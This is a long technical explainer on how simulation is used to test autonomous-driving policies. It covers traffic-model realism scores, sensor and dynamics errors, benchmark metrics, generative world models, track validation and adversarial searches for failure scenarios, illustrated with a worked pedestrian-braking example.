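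A high realism score is good evidence that ordinary traffic is realistic, but the score has a serious gap for safety testing because the recordings used as the standard contain so few dangerous moments. If a pedestrian steps out carelessly in one scene out of 10,000, a model that never generates such a pedestrian loses almost none of its score. A less safe traffic model can even score higher. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than policies trained by self-play with some human data, which scored 0.725. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore reports rates of collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations alongside the realism score.

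Testers also need to deliberately make one pedestrian careless. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* notes that most models at the top of the leaderboard don't offer such control. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as a reward for reinforcement learning, so some future gains in the score may come from fitting the score itself rather than from more realistic behavior.

### How the car moves

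The vehicle dynamics model computes the car's next position, heading and speed from the steering, throttle and brake commands. Simple versions treat the car as a point or a box that always responds exactly as commanded. Detailed versions include tyres, suspension and brake delays, but even these simplify how grip varies with road surface, load and tyre wear.

Some recent simulators don't model how the car responds to its controls. *ZYT-World* (2026) takes changes in position and heading as input, so another program must first calculate these from the control commands. If a tester feeds in the policy's planned path directly, the simulated car follows it perfectly, even round a bend that a real car couldn't take at that speed.

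The pedestrian example shows how much a modest error can matter. The simulated car brakes at 6 m/s², but suppose the real car, with worn tyres, manages only 5 m/s².

The reaction distance is still 6 m, but braking now takes 12² / (2 × 5) = 14.4 m. The car needs 20.4 m to stop instead of 18 m, and

z = (20.4 − 50) / 8 = −3.7

The real car therefore has 10.8 collisions per 100,000 step-outs, 3.4 times as many as the simulator predicts, although its stopping distance is only 13% longer. The difference is this large because collisions come from the tail of the bell curve, where a small change in distance changes the probability a lot.

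### What the sensors record

A simulator can leave out the sensors and give the policy the exact position of everyone nearby. Gigaflow did this, which is one reason a million kilometres cost so little to simulate. But a policy tested this way never fails to notice anyone. If a pedestrian's dark coat delays detection by 0.2 s, a car at 12 m/s travels another 2.4 m before braking. It then needs 20.4 m to stop, and its collision rate rises by a factor of 3.4, the same increase as with worn tyres.

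To include perception in the test, the simulator has to turn the scene into camera images and, for many cars, lidar measurements. CARLA draws its images from hand-made 3D models, like a video game. It can show any street from any angle, but the images look artificial, and a perception network may make different mistakes on them than on real ones.

Neural reconstruction, which AlpaSim uses, fits a 3D model to the recordings from a real drive and draws new views from it. The results can look very realistic near the original route. Farther away, the recording doesn't show what the cameras would have seen, and Waymo (2026) reports that the images break down.

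Weather is another difficulty, because a simulator's rain setting doesn't necessarily match real rain of that intensity. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes checking whether testers can measure the difference between simulated and real conditions, and whether that difference changes the test result. The second check is more useful to a safety team, because a simulated raindrop can look wrong without affecting how far away the car detects a pedestrian.

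### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

An open-loop test gives the policy a recorded moment and scores the path it plans. The policy then receives the next recorded moment, regardless of where its plan would have taken the car. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, and the policy must plan its next path from the resulting situation.

If a policy drifts 5 cm to the left every half-second, it ends a four-second plan 40 cm from the human driver's path. That error looks minor in an open-loop test, and the next test starts the car back in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the car is 2 m off after 20 seconds, probably in the next lane.

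NAVSIM is a well-known benchmark of the open-loop kind. It evaluates one four-second plan while other road users replay the recording. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for its main score:

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC falls to zero for a collision that is the car's fault, though some minor cases lower it less. DAC falls to zero for leaving the drivable area. TTC stands for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Because the formula multiplies by NC and DAC, comfort and progress can't make up for a serious crash. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92. A newer version adds rules on traffic lights and driving direction, and doesn't penalize a violation that the human driver also committed.

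Bench2Drive tests driving policies in closed loop on 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. It also reports a success rate, the share of routes the car finishes in time without a violation.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Other road users | A strong result |
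|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | One planned path of 4 s | Replayed | 93.5 out of 100 |
| nuPlan, reactive mode | Driving in recorded scenes | Rule-based cars | 91.6 out of 100 |
| Bench2Drive | Short routes with planned hazards | Reactive | 89.2 out of 100, with 70% of routes successful |
| Sim Agents | The traffic model, over 8 s | The subject of the test | 0.786 out of 1 |

To see whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop ones, Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight driving systems on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rankings largely agree, with a correlation of 0.90. An older open-loop measure, the average distance between the planned path and the human's, is of little use for predicting closed-loop scores. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 for this measure, but recalculating it from the seven systems in their table gives −0.14. With so few systems, neither value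 differs reliably from zero.

One exception is SafeDrive, which has the best NAVSIM collision score of the eight systems (99.5) and ranks third there overall, but ranks only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly, which is doubtful because their version of the driving score omits those penalties. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes this version. Across the eight systems, the Bench2Drive score correlates more strongly with NAVSIM's progress term (0.83) than with its collision term (0.45).

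Within nuPlan, agreement is also weaker for safety measures. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same intersection scenes in both modes and compared how often the time to collision fell below one second. The correlation was about 0.43.

The comparison with Bench2Drive also concerns designs more than trained policies, because researchers usually train a separate copy of a design for each benchmark. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, trains one copy for CARLA and another for NAVSIM's real images. A developer can't assume that one copy's score applies to the copy they want to release.

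Closed-loop tests can also use poor measures. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight systems, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97, compared with 0.06 for the paper's corrected version.

None of these averages is a failure probability. A policy that hit one pedestrian but otherwise completed all 220 Bench2Drive routes perfectly would have a driving score of 99.8. Even for a policy with no failures on the 220 routes, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of 1.4% on the failure probability per route. The routes also don't represent how often each situation occurs on real roads.

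### Generated worlds

A world model is a neural network that uses recent images and the car's movement to generate what the car's sensors would record next. It can replace the renderer and, in some designs, the traffic and physics programs.

World models are useful mainly because they can produce scenes nobody has recorded. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo shows generated camera and lidar data for a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant and a car going the wrong way. Engineers can change the car's route and the positions of other road users, and they can change the weather by typing a sentence. The model can also continue a real drive along a different route, where images from a reconstruction would break up.

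The British developer Wayve offers similar control over several cameras at once in *GAIA-2* (2025). Wayve claims that tests in the successor, GAIA-3, closely match results on the road and that it has to reject only a fifth as many generated tests as before, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. A tester would need the paired simulated and road results to judge the first claim. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes a mixed approach that reconstructs real scenes, varies the weather and lighting with the company's Cosmos models, and tests the policy in AlpaSim.

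Errors in a generated scene can affect the test result. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) explain one cause of these errors in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. The training videos show what happened after actions that human drivers chose, so they include many examples of gentle steering in a bend but very few of a sudden swerve towards a parked van. A faulty policy is likely to output these rare actions.

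The measurement used two openly available models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. For 400 clips, each model was instructed to generate a particular manoeuvre, and a separate network then recovered the path from the generated video. That network's average error on real clips was 0.77 m.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Correct manoeuvre (12.5% by chance) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
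| Time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista scored better on visual quality but followed instructions less well. The 1.8 m limit is half the width of an American lane. In the pedestrian example, the car needs 2.5 s to stop, so Vista's error would exceed the limit while the car was still braking. Even an error within the limit could matter, because the collision rate would rise by a factor of 2.5 if every stop were 1.8 m longer.

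Waymo's, Wayve's and NVIDIA's current models may be much more accurate than these two, but the problem gets worse the longer any test runs. *HelloWorld* (2026), which connects a world model to an open NVIDIA driving policy, notes that the policy acts on generated images while the world model builds on its own earlier output. Both drift away from the recorded drive together, and an error in one can cause an error in the other.

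False passes are hard to notice. Recorded drives contain few collisions, so a world model trained on them may show the car missing an obstacle it should have hit. *MiraBench* (2026) looked for a similar bias in world models for robots by changing the instructions so that the task should fail. One model still showed success in 60% of about 30 clips, while another never did. The samples are small and the tasks aren't driving, but the results show that the error can be common and varies greatly between models.

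*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) adds accident videos to the training data, then checks whether the models generate collisions in situations where none occurred. On nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives, no model generated false collisions in more than 1% of clips.

That may be accurate enough for comparing possible actions, but not for estimating a failure rate. If a world model produced a false collision in 0.1% of step-outs, it would add 100 false collisions per 100,000 step-outs to the 3.2 real ones in the pedestrian example, so about 97% of the simulated collisions would be false. Engineers could review the videos and discard most of the false collisions, but they couldn't find the real ones that the model had failed to generate.

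### Matched runs on a track

The most direct check is to run the same test on a track and in the simulator. Engineers use the same version of the policy in both, copy the starting speed and the dummy pedestrian's movement into the simulation, and compare what the two cars do.

In the pedestrian example, the dummy steps out 50 m ahead. The simulated car stops 32 m from the dummy, but the real car stops 29.6 m from it because it brakes at only 5 m/s². If results on the track vary by about 1 m from run to run, ten runs are more than enough to establish the 2.4 m difference. The engineers can then measure the deceleration directly and correct the simulator. They need new runs to check the correction, ideally at another speed.

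If the team had compared only whether the car hit the dummy, it would have found perfect agreement. The simulated and real cars have different outcomes only when the pedestrian steps out between 18 and 20.4 m ahead, which happens in about one step-out in 13,000. A better test deliberately uses a distance in that range, such as 19 m, where the simulated car stops a metre short and the real one hits the dummy at 3.7 m/s.

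Studies often stop before this point. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews 235 papers on differences between simulated and real tests. Of those papers, 179 propose ways to reduce a difference, but the review warns that doing so doesn't by itself make the test results credible. It calls for comparing both the vehicle's behaviour and the final verdict in matched runs, where feasible.

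### Which errors matter most

Engineers can't measure every input with equal care. Sensitivity analysis helps them choose which inputs to measure most carefully by changing one at a time and recording the effect on the result. Here each input in the pedestrian example gets 10% worse in turn while the others stay the same. Before any change, the rate is 3.2 collisions per 100,000 step-outs.

| Input | Original value | 10% worse | Collisions per 100,000 |
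|---|---|---|---|
| Average step-out distance | 50 m | 45 m | 37 |
| Speed | 12 m/s | 13.2 m/s | 15 |
| Spread of step-out distances | 8 m | 8.8 m | 14 |
| Braking | 6 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² | 6.3 |
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 0.55 s | 4.3 |

A test track is ideal for measuring braking and reaction time, but these matter least in this example. The average step-out distance matters most, and the team can learn it only by watching people on real streets. An error of the same percentage is also more likely in some inputs than in others. An engineer may know the speed to within 1% but the average step-out distance only to within 20%, so a proper analysis varies each input over its plausible range. It also varies several inputs together, since a wet street can reduce braking and delay detection at the same time.

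For inputs that vary naturally, such as step-out distances, the team records many real cases and checks whether the simulated distribution has the same average, spread and shape. This works well for common behaviour but is a weak check on rare events. Suppose 200 real step-outs fit the bell curve perfectly, with a measured spread of exactly 8 m. Because the sample is small, the true spread could still be anywhere from about 7.2 to 8.8 m, so the collision rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 14 per 100,000, even if the average distance were known exactly.

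### Pairing real and simulated drives

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, use simulation to make a small number of real drives more informative. For n real drives, they measure some quantity F on the road and the same quantity G in a simulation of that drive. They also run k further simulations with no real counterpart. Their estimate of the real average is

average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + β × average of G over the k extra simulations

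The number β controls how much the simulator contributes. If the simulator always reads 2 m too high, the error appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. The method therefore doesn't require an accurate simulator, only one whose results rise and fall with the real ones. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. When ρ is zero, the simulations add nothing.

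For the main road test, the team had 138 paired drives through intersections and 781 extra simulations in a neural reconstruction simulator. For one of the measures, the closest distance to another vehicle, the paired results had a correlation of 0.995. The simulations cut the variance by 82.9% and the standard error from about 1.02 to 0.42 m. Road tests alone would have required 807 drives for the same precision. By the formula, most of the remaining variance comes from the limited number of simulations, and with unlimited simulations the reduction could approach 99%.

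NVIDIA cites this correlation as evidence that AlpaSim is realistic, but it may be much weaker for a new policy that chooses different paths from the recorded ones. Each simulation starts from a recording of the same policy on the same road, so if the policy roughly repeats its original path, the distances to other vehicles will be similar almost automatically. In another experiment, with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulations didn't help.

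The simulated failure rate can also be badly wrong even when the correlation is high. With the braking error in the pedestrian example, the real car stops 2.4 m closer than the simulated one in nearly every step-out. The correlation is therefore almost 1, but the simulated collision rate is too low by a factor of 3.4.

Collisions are too rare for pairing to correct the collision rate directly. Even for the car that brakes at 5 m/s², there is a 98.5% chance that 138 real step-outs would include no collision. F would then be zero in every pair, so the calculation would set both β and the estimated collision rate to zero. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers averages and not rare extremes. The pairs are still useful for the continuous measure, because a team that finds the 2.4 m difference can correct its simulated stopping distances and recover the rate of 10.8.

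### Situations nobody has recorded

Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, points out that some events are too dangerous to stage even for a matched run. Testers therefore have to support some simulated results without a matching real event.

When a team has no recording of an event, it can often measure the parts separately. For a child running out on a wet road at night, it can measure braking on wet asphalt, detection of a child-sized dummy in the dark, and the speed at which children run. These measurements support the simulation as long as the parts don't affect one another in unexpected ways. Wet asphalt also reflects headlights, for example, so a detection test on a dry road could be misleading.

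Near misses can support a claim about rarer events. If the bell curve is right, 10,000 recorded step-outs should include about 62 closer than 30 m and nine closer than 25 m. A team can fit the curve without these cases and then check whether it predicts their number. Finding 30 cases under 25 m would show that the curve underestimates how often people step out that close to the car. Finding nine would be encouraging, but the data could barely test the curve below 18 m, where the car fails, because they would contain only 0.3 such cases on average.

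A second simulator from an independent team can also expose errors. If the two disagree about a rare event, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both may use the same tyre formula or have been trained on similar videos.

Oefinger and colleagues propose a ladder of requirements for generative world models. The model must look coherent, respond to the car's actions, and have a stated range of conditions and length of time for which its results are valid. It must then detect and reject requests outside that range. At higher levels, testers must be able to tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure, and show that results inside the stated range agree with results on the road. Oefinger and colleagues say that reliable general methods for detecting requests outside the range don't yet exist. A proposed addition to draft UN rules, listed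 in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would similarly require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain, whether or not it uses a generative model.

By this standard, the elephant on Waymo's generated road would be outside the range unless the company could show how elephants respond to approaching cars. The scene can still be useful, because if the policy fails, engineers can investigate the failure and try to reproduce it on a track with a large dummy. But if the policy passes ten thousand times, testers would have no grounds for counting those passes towards a failure rate.

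## Searching for the situations in which a policy fails

Testers learn nothing about a dangerous situation that they never simulate, however closely the simulator matches the road. If a tester draws step-outs at random in the pedestrian example, about 31,600 of them will end safely, on average, before the first collision. Many testers therefore use search programs that choose the disturbances deliberately.

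A search program treats the driving policy as a black box. It picks disturbances in the simulated environment to try to make the policy fail, runs the simulation and gets back a result, such as whether the car hit anyone or how close it came. The program doesn't need access to the policy's code or network weights, so a team can run the same search on a rule-based planner and on a neural network.

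### Random and grid search

The simplest search method samples disturbances at random from the traffic model until the policy fails. It requires no assumptions about where the failures are, and the number of runs it needs depends only on how rare they are, regardless of how many variables there are.

Grid search instead tries evenly spaced values, which works very well with one parameter. A hundred runs, with the pedestrian stepping out at 1 m, 2 m and so on up to 100 m, show that the car hits everyone who steps out at 17 m or less and nobody beyond that. But each extra parameter multiplies the number of runs. Testing ten values each for step-out distance, walking speed, car speed, road grip, light and rain would require a million runs.

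If the pedestrian can also change course during the drive, every time step adds more parameters. In a 2018 crosswalk study, the opponent set six numbers per pedestrian at each of up to 100 steps. With one pedestrian and 100 steps, that makes 600 numbers, and a grid with ten values for each would have 10⁶⁰⁰ points.

### Following a score towards a failure

A search finds failures much faster if it measures how close each safe run came to failing. Corso and colleagues call this measure a cost function, and it decreases as the drive gets closer to failure. Common choices are the smallest gap and the robustness score of a formal rule. In the pedestrian example, a step-out at 50 m leaves a gap of 32 m, and one at 40 m leaves 22 m. A straight line through these results puts the gap at zero for a step-out at 18 m, so the third run, at 17 m, can already be a collision.

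In real traffic, a search can seldom find a collision by steadily lowering its objective, such as the gap between the car and a pedestrian. When a car has stopped for a pedestrian standing right beside it, the gap is very small, but no small change to the scenario will cause a collision. To cause one, the opponent might have to keep the pedestrian away from the road at first, so that the car doesn't slow down.

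Several algorithms can escape local optima, where no small change makes the scenario more dangerous. Simulated annealing changes one scenario a little at a time and sometimes accepts a change that makes it less dangerous. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of scenarios, combine the most dangerous ones and randomly alter some values. Corso and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms are not guaranteed to find the worst case, but can work on problems with very many inputs, such as collision avoidance among several aircraft.

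Bayesian optimisation suits simulators in which each run takes a lot of computing time. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the results so far, and uses it to predict how dangerous each untried scenario would be and how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm then runs a scenario that is predicted to be dangerous or for which the prediction is very uncertain. Gaussian processes work poorly with many parameters or many runs, so Bayesian optimisation works best when a few numbers describe the whole scenario.

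All these methods search over the whole sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the drive. Testers can shorten the sequence by letting the disturbances change less often. For example, setting a pedestrian's six numbers four times in a drive instead of 100 reduces the sequence from 600 numbers to 24. However, the search then can't find a failure that depends on a quick series of movements.

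Testers can also build the sequence step by step. A rapidly exploring random tree grows branches from situations it has already reached towards ones it hasn't, so many sequences share the same beginning. The Stanford AI Lab describes researchers using this method to find failures of an adaptive cruise control system. The failures involved complex movements by the car in front that random sampling would rarely produce. However, the method needs a simulator that can return exactly to an earlier situation.

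The search may still find absurd failures. If the score rewards hard impacts, the opponent will put the pedestrian within 6 m of a car travelling at 12 m/s, so the car hits them before it starts to brake, and no policy could prevent the crash. Some researchers add a penalty when simulated road users break traffic law. This removes many absurd crashes, but real pedestrians break the law too, and a car has to cope with them. Penalizing the opponent for improbable disturbances allows law-breaking while discouraging absurd behaviour.

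### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed for the aircraft system ACAS X, turns the search for failures into a Markov decision process in which an opponent makes the decisions.

- The **state** is the current situation in the simulator. If the simulator keeps this hidden, the opponent can use the list of disturbances so far, because replaying them leads back to the same situation.
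- The **action** is the disturbance x for the next time step. The tested policy then responds as it would in any other simulation.
- The **reward** favours failures and, among failures, the more probable ones.

*Policy Validation* gives the reward for finding the most likely failure. Written in terms of disturbances, R′(s, x) is

- −∞ if the drive has ended without a failure
- 0 if the drive has ended in a failure
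- log p(x | s) at every other step

The logarithm is close to zero for a very probable disturbance and strongly negative for an improbable one. Adding up the logarithms gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, which is the log-probability of the whole sequence. The failure with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely failure. The infinite penalty ensures that even a far-fetched failure scores better than an ordinary safe drive. (Corso and colleagues print the formula as a cost to be minimised but leave the plus sign on log p, which would favour the least likely disturbances. The term should be −log p.)

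In the pedestrian example, the opponent chooses only the step-out distance. The table uses the natural logarithm of the probability density.

| Step-out distance | Log density | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | −3.0 | no collision | −∞ |
| Just under 18 m | −11.0 | collision | −11.0 |
| 10 m | −15.5 | collision | −15.5 |

The opponent therefore settles on a distance just under 18 m. If the engineers slow the car to 10 m/s and repeat the search, the most likely failure moves to just under 13.3 m and its reward falls to −13.5.

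The infinite penalty works in theory, but nearly every attempt early in the search ends safely. If all of these attempts score −∞, a learning algorithm can't rank them by how close they came to a collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one plus an optional term, such as the final distance between car and pedestrian. If the penalty is too small, the opponent learns to avoid collisions. In the pedestrian example, a penalty of 5 would give a safe step-out at 50 m a score of −8.0, which is better than any collision.

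*Policy Validation* also describes an opponent that tries to lower the policy's own reward while keeping the drive likely. This avoids the need to define failure separately, but the opponent would miss failures that the reward leaves out, such as the Tartu policy's way round the stop line.

### How much depends on the traffic model

Which failure is most likely depends on the probabilities the tester supplies. Suppose the opponent in the pedestrian example can also make the car's detector miss the pedestrian. The detector checks ten times a second, so each miss delays braking by 0.1 s, and the car travels another 1.2 m in that time.

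In one model, every check has a 10% chance of a miss, regardless of earlier checks. A miss lowers the opponent's score by 2.3 points, since ln 0.1 = −2.3. It also lets the pedestrian step out 1.2 m farther away, but this raises the score by only 0.6 points. The opponent therefore uses no misses, and the most likely failure is still a pedestrian stepping out just under 18 m away.

In another model, the first check also has a 10% chance of a miss, but after a miss the next check has a 90% chance of another, perhaps because the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat. The first miss still lowers the score by 2.3 points, but each further miss lowers it by only 0.1. In the most likely failure, a pedestrian now steps out 44 m ahead, an unremarkable distance, and the detector misses them for 2.2 seconds. This sequence scores −10.1, including the chance that the detector then recovers, compared with −11.1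 for the close step-out.

After seeing the first result, an engineer would make the car slow down near parked vans. After seeing the second, they would work on perception. The models differ only in whether missed detections happen in a row, and a team could easily get this wrong.

### Tree search, reinforcement learning and the crosswalk study

The opponent can find its best disturbances by Monte Carlo tree search. The algorithm follows the most promising branch of disturbances and adds a new one at the end. It then simulates the rest of the drive and uses the result to update the value of every step on that branch. The search can work with very little access to the simulator. In the aircraft study, the opponent supplied only seeds for the simulator's random-number generators, so a company could allow such a test without revealing how its system works.

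Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the next disturbance from the current state. The network doesn't have to store every sequence, so it can handle longer drives. It also works with randomness that the opponent doesn't control. Corso and colleagues warn that training may need many simulations and can be brittle.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019; first released in 2018) compared the two approaches on a simulated car with a driving policy far simpler than modern ones. The car followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model and approached a crosswalk at 25 mph on an otherwise empty road. Its deliberate flaw was that it ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road. At each step, the opponent set every pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and four errors in the car's measurements of their position and velocity.

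| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

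In all three cases, reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those tree search found. Koren and colleagues also report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps. That is true for the first and last rows, but in the middle row it needed 43% as many. The step counts for tree search are the average over 100 runs multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. In the middle row, a single tree search run took about 18,500 steps on average to find a collision, far fewer than reinforcement learning used.

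The middle row also shows the flaw that the search exposed. A pedestrian who walks straight on at 1.4 m/s reaches the middle of the lane after 2.9 s, and a car that starts 35 m away reaches the crosswalk after 3.1 s. The opponent hardly had to do anything, so the reward is close to zero. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's sensing beyond the kerb.

In the other two cases, the opponent steered a pedestrian into the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian and say such crashes don't help the designer. They propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, using formal rules such as RSS. This would make the results more useful, but the search would depend on the definition of responsibility.

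The probabilities in the study are rough as well. In its model, pedestrians on average hold their course regardless of what the car does. The reward uses −log(1 + M) instead of the log-probability, where M is how far a disturbance is from its average, in standard deviations. A single swerve of eight standard deviations is penalized 2.2 points, and four swerves of two standard deviations are penalized 4.4 in total. Under a bell curve, the penalties would be 32 and 8. The reward therefore penalizes one violent movement less than several mild ones, although the mild ones are vastly more likely under the bell curve.

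The distance term in the reward is another expert assumption. It speeds up learning by bringing pedestrians close to the car, but it could also trap the search in scenarios where pedestrians stand next to a stopped car. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) presents a way to search without this kind of guidance. As Corso and colleagues explain, the method explores with a tree search, then refines what it finds with reinforcement learning.

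### Many copies of one failure

A search that has found one failure tends to keep finding slight variations of it. In the pedestrian example, step-outs at 17.9, 17.8 and 17.7 m are counted as separate failures, although an engineer would see one problem. A report of 500 collisions may therefore reflect only two or three faults in the policy.

One way to add variety is to reject new scenarios that are too similar to those already found. Another is to search for a description instead of a single example. Corso and colleagues describe a method that evolves short logical rules until every sequence of disturbances that fits a rule causes a failure. For the car at 12 m/s, such a rule would be "the pedestrian steps out less than 18 m ahead". An engineer can see the cause of the failures from that rule, but would find it hard to work out from hundreds of separate recordings.

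*Policy Validation* suggests that engineers replay any failure they find and judge whether it merits concern. If it does, they can give the policy more extreme manoeuvres, change its reward, improve the vehicle or the optimiser, or decide not to release the system.

### Altering recorded traffic

The pedestrians in the crosswalk study moved according to a simple formula. Newer methods start from a recording of real traffic and change what one road user does, which keeps the roads and most of the movements realistic.

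According to *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), CAT replaces one vehicle's path with a collision-prone one, while SEAL controls the vehicle with learned driving skills. Both methods need a suitable vehicle in the recording. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) applied CAT to 1,314 recorded scenes and obtained 441 valid collisions after filtering, or about a third.

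Adv-BMT inserts a new vehicle at a random starting position relative to the tested car, which limits the variety of collisions. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* instead constructs the moment of impact and generates movements that could have led to it. Because the scene is built to contain a crash, the tester still has to run it forwards with the policy in control to see whether the policy would have avoided the crash.

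*SaFeR* (2026) keeps the opponent's behaviour plausible by restricting it to movements that are likely under a learned traffic model. In the first phase of its evaluation, however, the tested car replays its recorded path and can't brake or steer away, so the collision rate measures how well the opponent can hit a car that doesn't react.

### Diffusion models

Many generators from 2025 and 2026 use diffusion models, which start with random paths and correct them in many small steps until they resemble recorded traffic. During these steps, the generator also pushes the paths towards a collision. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes one method that aims to increase the risk and stop the tested car from completing its task, while respecting traffic rules and physics. *RiskFlow* (2026) argues that errors accumulate over the many steps and that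 they take a lot of computation, so it generates a scenario in one step.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, point out that this kind of guidance only makes a collision more likely. They use a related technique, flow matching, and adjust the opponent's path at every step until it meets conditions on the point of contact, the angle and the severity of the impact. The user can choose a rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on collision. In closed-loop tests with rule-based planners, up to 46.4% of scenes from the nuScenes dataset and 83.1% of scenes from nuPlan ended in a collision. They report that these rates are well above those of three earlier generators, but describe the realism only as "competitive".

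They also claim to guarantee precise control of the collision, yet more than half of the nuScenes scenes ended without one. This is presumably because the guarantee applies to the tested car's predicted path, but the simulation replans every vehicle's movement twice a second. The scenes without a collision may be as informative to a safety team as the others, because they show that a well-aimed attack was avoidable.

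High collision rates are easy to achieve with unrealistic traffic, so a fair comparison of scenario generators has to measure realism too. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) measures it for its own generator, AdvScene, and an earlier one, SceneControl. Vehicles were already colliding at the start in 8.88% of cases with AdvScene and 15.99% with SceneControl. Training AdvScene by reinforcement learning to produce dangerous scenes left most measures of realism about the same. But when the researchers also asked for the opponent to start far from the tested car, the mismatch with recorded traffic grew more than sixfold for starting speeds and seventeenfold for the distance to each vehicle's destination, making AdvScene less realistic than SceneControl on those two measures.

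*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) treats fewer collisions as better when its model simulates ordinary traffic, but more collisions as better when the same model is used as the opponent. Comparing collision rates therefore requires knowing which task each one comes from.

It also matters whether the search accounts for the particular policy's weaknesses. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a simplified copy of the tested planner to find scenes that are hard for the planner, then trains the planner on them. The table shows the collision rates of two planners in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test of dangerous situations, after training on different kinds of scene.

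| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Written by rules | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial, but not aimed at a particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Aimed at the planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Training DiffusionDrive on general adversarial scenes didn't help, while training it on scenes aimed at its own weaknesses roughly halved its collision rate. But in an open-loop test with adversarial traffic, the general scenes gave DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate, so a team that relied on that test would have chosen the wrong training data.

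### Language models

Language models let a tester describe a dangerous situation in ordinary words. *AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier approaches. ChatScene turns the description into a script for the CARLA simulator, but the resulting movements tend to be unrealistic. LD-Scene turns the description into a mathematical objective that guides a diffusion model, but complicated interactions are hard to express as an objective.

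One system generates requested scenarios, such as a car cutting in and causing a rear-end collision, in two stages. First, a language model takes the request and outputs accelerations step by step, while another language model checks each plan and returns any that break the rules. The first model then picks key points from the finished paths, and a diffusion model generates smoother, more realistic paths through them.

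In the first stage, the language model drives both cars. It can keep the tested car at a constant speed so that the requested crash happens, even though a real policy might well have braked. A collision in the finished scene therefore does not show that any policy would fail. Testers also get only the situations they think to request, although a language model can suggest variations. An automated search is more likely to find something nobody expected, such as the gap at the end of a stop line.

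### When a search finds nothing

A search may run for a week without finding a collision because the policy is safe, because the search got stuck, because the disturbances didn't include one that would make the policy fail, or because the definition of failure left something out. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure testers can be that a system is safe after finding no failures.

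When n random drives produce no failures, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 3/n on the failure probability. The formula doesn't apply to a guided search, because the opponent doesn't draw its scenarios independently from the traffic model. For example, if the pedestrian steps out at around 45 m in all of ten thousand runs, those runs provide no evidence about what happens at 17 m.

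Corso and colleagues describe measures of how thoroughly the tests cover the space of possible disturbances. One such measure, dispersion, is the size of the largest untested gap. If the tests have a pedestrian step out at 10 m, 20 m and so on up to 100 m, no distance in that range is more than 5 m from a tested one. A policy that loses sight of pedestrians only between 31 and 34 m, perhaps because of a lamp post, would still pass every test. With hundreds of parameters, no feasible number of tests comes close to covering the space.

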